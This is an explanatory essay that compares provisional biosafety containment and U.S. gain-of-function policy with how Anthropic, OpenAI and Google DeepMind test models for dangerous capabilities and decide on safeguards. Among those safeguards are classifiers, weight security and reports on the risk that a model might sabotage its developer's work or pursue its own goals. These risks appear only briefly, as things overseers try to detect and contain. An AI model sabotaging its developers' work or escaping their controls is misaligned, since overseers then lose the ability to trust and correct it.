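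Comparison with the SARS virus gave laboratories a reasonable containment level for SARS-CoV-2 within weeks, but it did not show how the pandemic would unfold. People with SARS were mostly infectious after they became ill, so health authorities could isolate them in time, whereas people with SARS-CoV-2 often passed it on before they had symptoms or without ever having any. The new virus also killed a much smaller proportion of those it infected.

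Health authorities simplified testing as COVID-19 became familiar, but American guidance continued to recommend BSL-3 for growing SARS-CoV-2 even after vaccines became available in December 2020. Treatment had improved, but a culture still contained a great deal of virus, and new variants could partly evade the immunity that people had acquired.

### Two experiments with disputed containment

An experiment can also give an engineered organism a hazard that neither parent organism had. In 2001, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra described a mousepox virus they had altered in the hope of making mice infertile, which might have controlled Australia's mouse plagues. Instead, the virus killed mice that normally resist mousepox, as well as many that the researchers had vaccinated.

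Mousepox is not known to infect people, so the virus posed little direct danger to the staff. But it belongs to the same family as smallpox, and the result suggested that someone might be able to make a human poxvirus that overcame a vaccine. Critics asked whether the team should have published the result, and the researchers replied that other scientists needed the warning.

Jackson and Ramshaw's team started with a familiar virus and had reasonable expectations about what the change would do, and the two said the outcome was unexpected. Two other virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later that year that earlier research should have allowed the team to predict it. If the same thing had happened with a human pathogen, staff might have relied on a vaccine that no longer protected them.

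Both could be partly right, since a clue that looks obvious after an experiment may have been one of many before it. But the disagreement is a problem for any rule that relies on what experts would expect, because the answer depends on which experts someone asks.

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University released a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus that combined the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, with the rest of an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all.

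The hybrid virus was deadlier than one of its parents, the Omicron variant then circulating, but less deadly than the other, the early strain that had supplied most of its genome. Newspapers compared it with Omicron and reported that the university had made a more lethal virus. The university replied that the hybrid was less lethal than the early strain, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work at BSL-3.

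The 80% figure does not translate into a human death rate because these mice were unusually vulnerable to SARS-CoV-2. The early strain killed all of them but only around 1% of the people it infected. The experiment also did not measure how easily the hybrid spread. But critics wanted a review before the work began because a virus that combined Omicron's ability to evade immunity with the early strain's severity could have been a serious problem outside the laboratory.

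A committee that started from the more dangerous parent, as NIH now proposes, would have chosen BSL-3, the level the laboratory used. The remaining dispute was about who should have reviewed the experiment. The federal institute that funded some of the group's research said it had learned of the experiment from the press and would have wanted to discuss it first. The university said it had paid for the experiment itself and did not need federal approval. BSL-3 may have been a sensible choice, but the funder could not check it beforehand.

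### Federal review of gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, so governments have tried to identify the experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to the public. Reviewing these experiments differs from choosing a biosafety level because reviewers may conclude that no laboratory should do the work.

In May 2024, the White House issued a policy that extended federal review to more pathogen experiments than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The policy covered research that someone could misuse, and applied closer scrutiny to research that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls,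 gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the previous guidance but criticised the government for planning to tell the public so little about the research it reviewed.

The policy never took effect as planned. Institutions had prepared for it to begin on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that a funding pause would last until the government had a safer and more enforceable policy. The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

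The administration released the replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). It moves from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The policy names seven outcomes of concern, including making an organism more harmful or transmissible, weakening the effect of a vaccine, changing which species an organism infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen (U.S. Government, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

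The government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek or achieve one of these outcomes, or have "a substantial risk" of doing so. If an experiment only "could potentially" produce such an outcome, the government may fund it after an independent review body has checked that it is not in the prohibited class.

Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the proposal falls into either class. If it might, the scientist and an institutional panel prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If a funding agency is considering the proposal, the independent body must then receive a full assessment and a plan to prevent any prohibited research. The body should normally respond within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no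 concern.

All of this requires a forecast. Under the policy, an outcome has "the potential" to occur if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 policy used much the same test for results that experts could "reasonably" anticipate. Neither test sets a numerical probability, and the new policy does not define the "substantial risk" that determines whether work is banned or reviewed.

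Even an accurate forecast for each experiment can miss a danger that builds up over many. Suppose that every experiment in a field has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous organism, and that reviewers regard 1% as highly unlikely. If laboratories carry out 100 such experiments independently, the chance of at least one dangerous result is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The actual chances may be far lower. The calculation only illustrates why a rule applied to one proposal at a time can miss the risk from a whole field.

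The policy's second defence against surprises is to require scientists to keep assessing funded work. If a project may have crossed into the prohibited class, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. They can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report an unexpected result. A team in the position of the Canberra researchers would therefore have to recognise the importance of its result, even if it had not predicted it. The organism would already exist by then, so the team would depend on the containment it had chosen beforehand.

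Vague wording can cause errors in either direction. Lipsitch says the policy could prove anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) is more worried about restriction, and argues that the broad categories would impede work on infectious disease and future outbreaks. Critics had raised the same concern about the 2025 order, which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported could curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefits.

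Tuberculosis research is an example. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. The disease is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. The government is keeping the projects on hold until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the new reviews. Agencies have until mid-November to publish guidance for research institutions.

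Supporters of the policy think a fixed list would be worse. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain experiments because, he argues, no list can cover everything that biology might produce. He also distinguishes natural viruses, which already threaten people, from laboratory-made ones. In *Headwinds and harm*, he describes laboratory-made viruses as "of unknown potential" because some might do little while others could be extremely dangerous. He regards that uncertainty as a reason not to make them. The same uncertainty makes it hard for a reviewer to decide which proposals belong in the prohibited class.

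The policy also leaves a gap that the Boston case exposed, because the ban and the independent review apply only to federally funded work. An institution that receives federal life-sciences money must evaluate all its research in this area, but it could begin a privately funded experiment of concern without permission and would have to report it once a year. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all such research in the United States.

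### What makes provisional containment workable

Provisional biosafety levels rely on a few practical advantages that have little to do with the numbered scale. The most useful is a known relative of the new pathogen, from which a laboratory can judge which routes of infection to guard against first and how bad the consequences could be. This worked well for SARS-CoV-2, but the mousepox case shows that one change can make the comparison unreliable. Because a relative only narrows the possibilities, laboratories still need extra precautions against unexpected hazards.

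Biologists can also begin with a few millilitres in one laboratory, which exposes few people. The Asilomar participants took scale into account when they singled out cultures of more than 10 litres. Starting small also makes caution less of a burden, since a few specialised laboratories can do the first studies while everyone else waits. Small samples give less protection against an organism that spreads easily between people, because one infected worker could start an outbreak.

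Scientists can then test the organism while it is contained. The mice at Fort Detrick could have fallen ill without endangering anyone outside, because the researchers had chosen maximum containment before they knew the result. Some AI researchers have proposed the same order for training, with strict containment as the default. But a test that finds no hazard is reassuring only if it resembles the way people could be harmed. According to CDC, the spread of a disease from an infected animal to its cagemate is reliable evidence of a hazard, but a failure to spread does not rule one out. The bacteria that cause tularaemia and Q fever rarely spread between caged animals, yet both have infected many laboratory workers.

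A laboratory can usually destroy an organism that proves too dangerous. Heat or disinfectant kills a culture, and freezers hold a limited number of vials. In 2005, a Canadian laboratory found that routine test kits contained the influenza strain that caused the 1957 pandemic. Younger people had little immunity to it, and the kits had gone to thousands of laboratories in 18 countries. The distributor knew who had received them, the WHO asked the recipients to destroy the samples, and nearly all did within weeks. Nobody is known to have caught the virus from the kits.

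A recall of this kind depends on good records. In 2014, government scientists clearing a storeroom on NIH's campus found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Countries had agreed decades earlier to destroy their stocks or transfer them to two approved laboratories, but nobody knew these vials were there.

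## How do AI developers decide which safeguards a model needs?

A biosafety committee can estimate the risk of an engineered virus from its parent organisms before anyone makes it. AI developers rely much more on testing the model itself. They name dangerous abilities in advance, test new models for them, and add safeguards if a model has one or if they cannot rule it out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work roughly this way. Anthropic has revised its rules many times and usually explained why, so its record is a good guide to the method's problems.

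### A test at every fourfold increase

A model's abilities can grow throughout training, so a developer that tested only at the end might discover that it had kept a dangerous model behind ordinary security for weeks. But developers cannot test constantly, because a thorough test is slow and testers usually have to fine-tune the partly trained model first. In 2023, Anthropic tried to solve this problem by testing at fixed intervals and designing the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous.

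Anthropic measured the intervals in effective compute. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and effective compute is roughly the amount the model would have needed without any improvements in technique. If a new training method, running on the same chips for the same time, produces a model that the old method could have matched only with four times as much arithmetic, effective compute has quadrupled. To estimate effective compute, Anthropic tracked measures of ability such as the average prediction error on text held back from training.

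Anthropic promised to test for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a new training run. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still six times below the danger point.

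The arithmetic is simple if the trip point is 1 and the danger point is 6. A model at 0.9 passes the test, and its next test comes at

4 × 0.9 = 3.6

This time the test gives a warning while the model is still safely below 6. Even a model that passes at just under 1 is tested again at just under 4. Its effective compute could then grow by another 50% before it became dangerous, so training can continue while the testers finish their work.

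Now suppose that the true gap is threefold, so the danger point is 3. The model that passed at 0.9 is already dangerous when the test trips at 3.6. Some models would still be caught in time: one that last passed at 0.7 faces its next test at 2.8. A model overshoots only if its last pass was above 0.75. If that last pass is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 1 on a logarithmic scale, the chance of overshooting is

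ln(1 / 0.75) / ln 4 ≈ 21%

If Anthropic overestimated the buffer by a factor of two, about one model in five would pass the danger point before testers caught it. Testers would have less time than planned with the others.

Anthropic also decided in advance what to do if a test suggested that a model was close to becoming dangerous. If the stricter containment measures were ready, staff would apply them before training continued. If not, they would pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If it had, the company would improve the test and amend the policy. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.

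The company also planned for a model that turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. Staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger was great enough to delete them. If the company found that it had underestimated a model already on the market, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers.

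### The buffer that nobody could measure

A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company fixed the lateness by extending the three-month interval to six months, and it began to track the omissions.

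The review also found that tests in one domain had not been designed to provide the sixfold buffer. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed little risk while models' abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need proper predictions later.

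More diligent testing would not have solved this problem, because nobody can know that a test triggers six times below the danger point without knowing where that point is, and nobody had yet tested a model there. Microbiologists can estimate an infectious dose from past infections or animal experiments, but Anthropic had to guess how far its current model was from abilities that no model had shown.

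Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the October 2024 version of its policy because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the exact buffer with confidence. A fourfold rise in effective compute still led to a full assessment, but staff no longer relied on a fixed list of tests. They had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold.

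Anthropic made two other changes that moved the scheme further from its original design. It turned its autonomy threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more investigation, after deciding that the ability to do many two- to eight-hour tasks did not alone mean a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. It also began to use "ASL" only for safeguards and no longer for models.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it developed models at the current level. It argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into groups that match ordered levels. The WHO had made a similar judgement about laboratory precautions in 2020.

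### What counted as dangerous in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the procedure in place by May 2025, which had several stages. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. A model met this standard if its effective compute, judged by automated tests in the relevant areas, had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Models that met it went through a comprehensive assessment.

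That assessment was meant to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold unless widely available ways of improving it after training advanced surprisingly. If staff could not show this, the company would act as though the model had passed the threshold. Staff would then check whether the stricter safeguards were good enough and test the model again to make sure it did not need even stricter ones.

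Two thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. Two more thresholds covered AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

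Each threshold had its own list of safeguards. Anthropic required both the security and the deployment measures of ASL-3 for CBRN-3. For the lower research threshold, it required only the security measures, together with a written argument that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattack abilities. It kept them on a list to investigate because it was unclear when they would need stricter safeguards, or whether they might help defenders as much as attackers.

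The 2025 version also required a model to move up a tier unless staff could make a convincing case for leaving it where it was. Under the 2023 rules, a model had moved up when a test result triggered the change. The new rule made precautionary assignment, in which a developer applies the stricter tier without finding that the hazard is present, part of the ordinary procedure.

### The first use of ASL-3

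Anthropic soon needed the new rule for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the CBRN-3 threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In one small trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, and kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at ASL-2.

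The deployment measures narrowly targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They relied mainly on classifiers, separate models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material. The security measures included requiring two people to approve certain kinds of access and limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that held the weights. Weights are enormous files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to be noticed.

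Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, much as laboratories chose strict containment for SARS-CoV-2 in early 2020 before they knew how dangerous the virus was. Anthropic later reported that the burden on its operations had been reasonable. Most customers never ask for anything that resembles weapons work, so an unnecessary upgrade would have done them little harm. Stopping training for six months would have been harder to justify on the same evidence.

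The decision looks less strict because Anthropic had narrowed its definition of ASL-3 security eight days before the release. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger from CBRN-3 abilities was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights.

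That argument is reasonable for this threat, but the timing is awkward because the company that had to meet the standard could also change it. A laboratory that finds BSL-3 too demanding cannot rewrite the national biosafety manual a week before starting work.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets out its rules in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

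| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
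| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in when safeguards must be in place. For a High model, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and adequate protection against misuse before release. For a Critical model, it needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. A system that can break into well-defended computers on its own, for example, might do serious damage from inside the company.

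In 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them. This default was stricter than leaving the level blank, as Anthropic did with ASL-4, but it still postponed the difficult task of choosing the safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, GPT-6 Astra, because of its cybersecurity abilities.

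OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it can run often. If a model scores above a set level, experts may carry out a slower investigation, or the company may treat the model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI chose the second option in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer. It applied its High safeguards for biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made the same kind of judgement about Opus 4 two months earlier, under different rules.

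### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold below the critical level. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

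This is the same idea as Anthropic's buffer. When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024, it gave a similar schedule, aiming to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version contains no such multiple. The company may test more often, or lower the alert threshold, if progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate. That is sensible, but outsiders can no longer calculate whether the buffer is larger than the interval between tests.

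After an alert, staff examine how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response, but stricter safeguards do not follow automatically. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. If a model reaches a critical level, the company has to write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and a governance committee has to approve it before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the 2025 version extends this review to large-scale use inside the company.

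All three companies' rules therefore have the same weakness. They work best if tests can show first that a model is approaching a threshold, and then that it has crossed it. By early 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its tests often could not confirm that a model had crossed a threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it said it had rewritten the policy because the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company was still very unsure whether they had passed it.

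It used biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Claude models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not enough to show that the risk was high, because someone who can answer difficult questions about viruses may still be unable to grow one. Anthropic had also supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

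On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's lower threshold for AI research capability. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements that were more subjective than it would have liked. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had already decided to write a report on every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, covering the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

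Anthropic handled much of this uncertainty internally by applying safeguards as a precaution whenever staff could not rule out the hazard, then carrying on. But it had also hoped that its thresholds would persuade others. In 2023, it expected that when a model reached an important threshold, it could show the evidence to governments and competitors and urge them to act too. Being unable to rule out a hazard turned out to be a weak argument for asking a whole industry to accept burdensome restrictions.

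When people in Marburg fell ill in 1967, their illness made it clear that the virus was dangerous, and other laboratories could use the same evidence. An AI developer that prevents any harm by applying safeguards early may never get such evidence, which is an important difference from the history of biosafety.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic gave other reasons besides ambiguity. It wrote that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The higher safety levels also looked very hard for one company to reach alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, had described five levels of security for model weights. The fifth, intended to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

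Anthropic divided its policy into a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. It recommends the measures on the second list but does not promise to take them alone. Anthropic could have kept its tiers by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected that option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

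Anthropic describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build better safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In this view, one company's promise to keep its risk low may not make the world safer.

Since the rewrite, Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for the protections its models have now, but it no longer plans future safeguards as escalating tiers called ASL-4 and ASL-5. It found that a fixed list of controls for abilities that did not yet exist was "overly rigid". For those abilities, it now specifies what a developer should be able to argue, for example that using the model or stealing its weights will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

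Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also removed the 2023 commitment to pause when safeguards fell behind. Anthropic had even promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Version 3.0 also lacks the general commitment that opened the 2025 policy, which was not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It may stop delaying if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.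 In other cases it can still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic may now also justify going ahead partly because its models add little to the risk that competitors already create, which it could not do in 2023. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge the full risk from its models, even when it believes they add little.

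### For and against the rewrite

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), assessed the new policy in their own names soon after it appeared. They say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that their first reaction was rather negative. They became more positive after studying the policy closely, but still had several objections.

They worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company can expect harsh criticism and perhaps new regulation if it breaks a public promise to pause, but less of both if it publishes a report admitting to high risks and releases the model anyway. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was real, which might have helped solve the collective action problem.

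They are less alarmed by this than some other critics because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. The promise was also weaker than it looked. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Starting with the policy's second version, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund note that many people still understood the commitment as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Some of those people now trust its other promises less.

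Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many using Anthropic's as a model. Williams and Freund think some of them may now weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They also argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

On the other hand, Williams and Freund think the old rules encouraged the wrong behaviour. If admitting that a model had passed a threshold meant a very expensive upgrade or a pause, Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. That incentive could easily affect the outcome in the zone of ambiguity, where the evidence supports more than one answer. The escape clause would have similarly tempted the company to argue that the added risk was small. They conclude that being open about these constraints is better than retaining a commitment the company would not follow.

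They also see value in two new kinds of document. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall judgement of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, which matters because a model can be dangerous before release. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for better safeguards. Anthropic does not treat these goals as binding, but it promises to report its progress.

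Both depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement, because the company sets the goals, assesses its progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. One early goal was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal was specific and the comparison was sensible, but Anthropic itself set the goal and judged that it had been met.

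Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have paused under the old rules. If so, the rewrite removed a real safeguard, but if Anthropic would have found a reason to continue, the rewrite mostly made its position easier to see. This can't be tested, but the policy's history gives some support to the second view. Anthropic had already dropped the buffer, changed the autonomy threshold and narrowed its security standard when it judged that they no longer fitted. Still, Anthropic credits the old commitments with pushing it to develop better classifiers, so a promise may be useful even if the company would not have kept it in the hardest case.

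### The policy after the rewrite

Anthropic updated the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one covers the automation of research.

The lower weapons threshold is similar to the old CBRN-3 threshold but no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach it. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a rare expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and complete every step from design to release. For such a model, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range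 of uses. Anthropic recommends that the industry go further and protect its models even against well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic revised the definition of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model crosses CB-2 only if it can replace a scarce expert, and a model can be very helpful without doing that. But the boundary between the two is difficult to locate with tests.

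The research threshold has caused even more trouble. A model can reach it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic explains what doubling means with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of

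3 × 3 = 9

At double speed, a year would bring two normal years of progress, so the factor would be

9 × 9 = 81

rather than 18. This is also much more than doubling the productivity of researchers, who may be held up by a shortage of chips or by slow experiments. Anthropic had to clarify the difference in April 2026 because readers had understood the first wording in both ways. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were helping a great deal but overall progress was steady or slowing. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

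Four months later, Anthropic decided it had met this threshold. METR, the testing group formerly known as ARC Evals, had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that Anthropic had removed a lot from the public version of the review, which made the findings harder for others to check.

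Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

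Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The threshold allows for this, since it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Anthropic had made its decision about Opus 4 after staff tested the finished model and could not rule out a hazard. In November, it applied a threshold because of models it had not yet built, which is closer to a biosafety committee's review of a proposed experiment.

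The company's obligations under the decision are less clear. For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, central records of all its important development work, and regular checks on how its models behave. But its promise to delay development applies when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and also has clear evidence that competitors do not. Outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report also depends on whether the report covers such a model. A judgement about the general pace of research does not establish whether any of these conditions is met.

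Anthropic's chief executive announced further steps at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends largely on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about the essay, Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt.

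Delaying training is the kind of containment precaution that Anthropic's first policy promised in 2023, although that policy made a test result the trigger. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

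## How much can be known of a model's dangerous capabilities, and when?

Before training a model, a developer can forecast fairly accurately how well it will predict text, but not what harm it could help someone do. Tests during and after training give better evidence, but they show only what testers managed to get the model to do. Under any system of tiers, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability late will also be late in adding the safeguards for it.

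### What scaling laws predict

The most reliable forecasts concern a model's loss, which is the pre-training penalty, −log *p*, averaged over a large body of text that the model has not seen before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more weights, data and compute. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula of this kind, known as a scaling law:

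*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can always guess the next word. Researchers train many small models to estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

Both fractions are power laws. Multiplying *N* by ten always shrinks *A* / *N*^α by the same factor, however large the model already is. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. If a developer divides extra compute between weights and data in the best way, the loss above *E* shrinks in proportion to *C*^−γ, where *C* is the amount of compute and

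γ = αβ / (α + β) ≈ 0.15

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by about 30% (10^−0.15 ≈ 0.7). OpenAI used a similar curve to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A good forecast of the loss says little about any particular ability, because the loss is an average over everything in the text. Suppose that one token in a million depends on some specialised piece of knowledge, and that training raises the model's probability for the right token from 10% to 90%. The penalty on those tokens falls by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which is a big improvement. But the average loss falls by only

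2.2 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000022

A large model could go from ignorance to expertise in a narrow and dangerous subject while its total loss stayed on the predicted curve. That total is somewhere around 2, and the change in it would be too small to notice.

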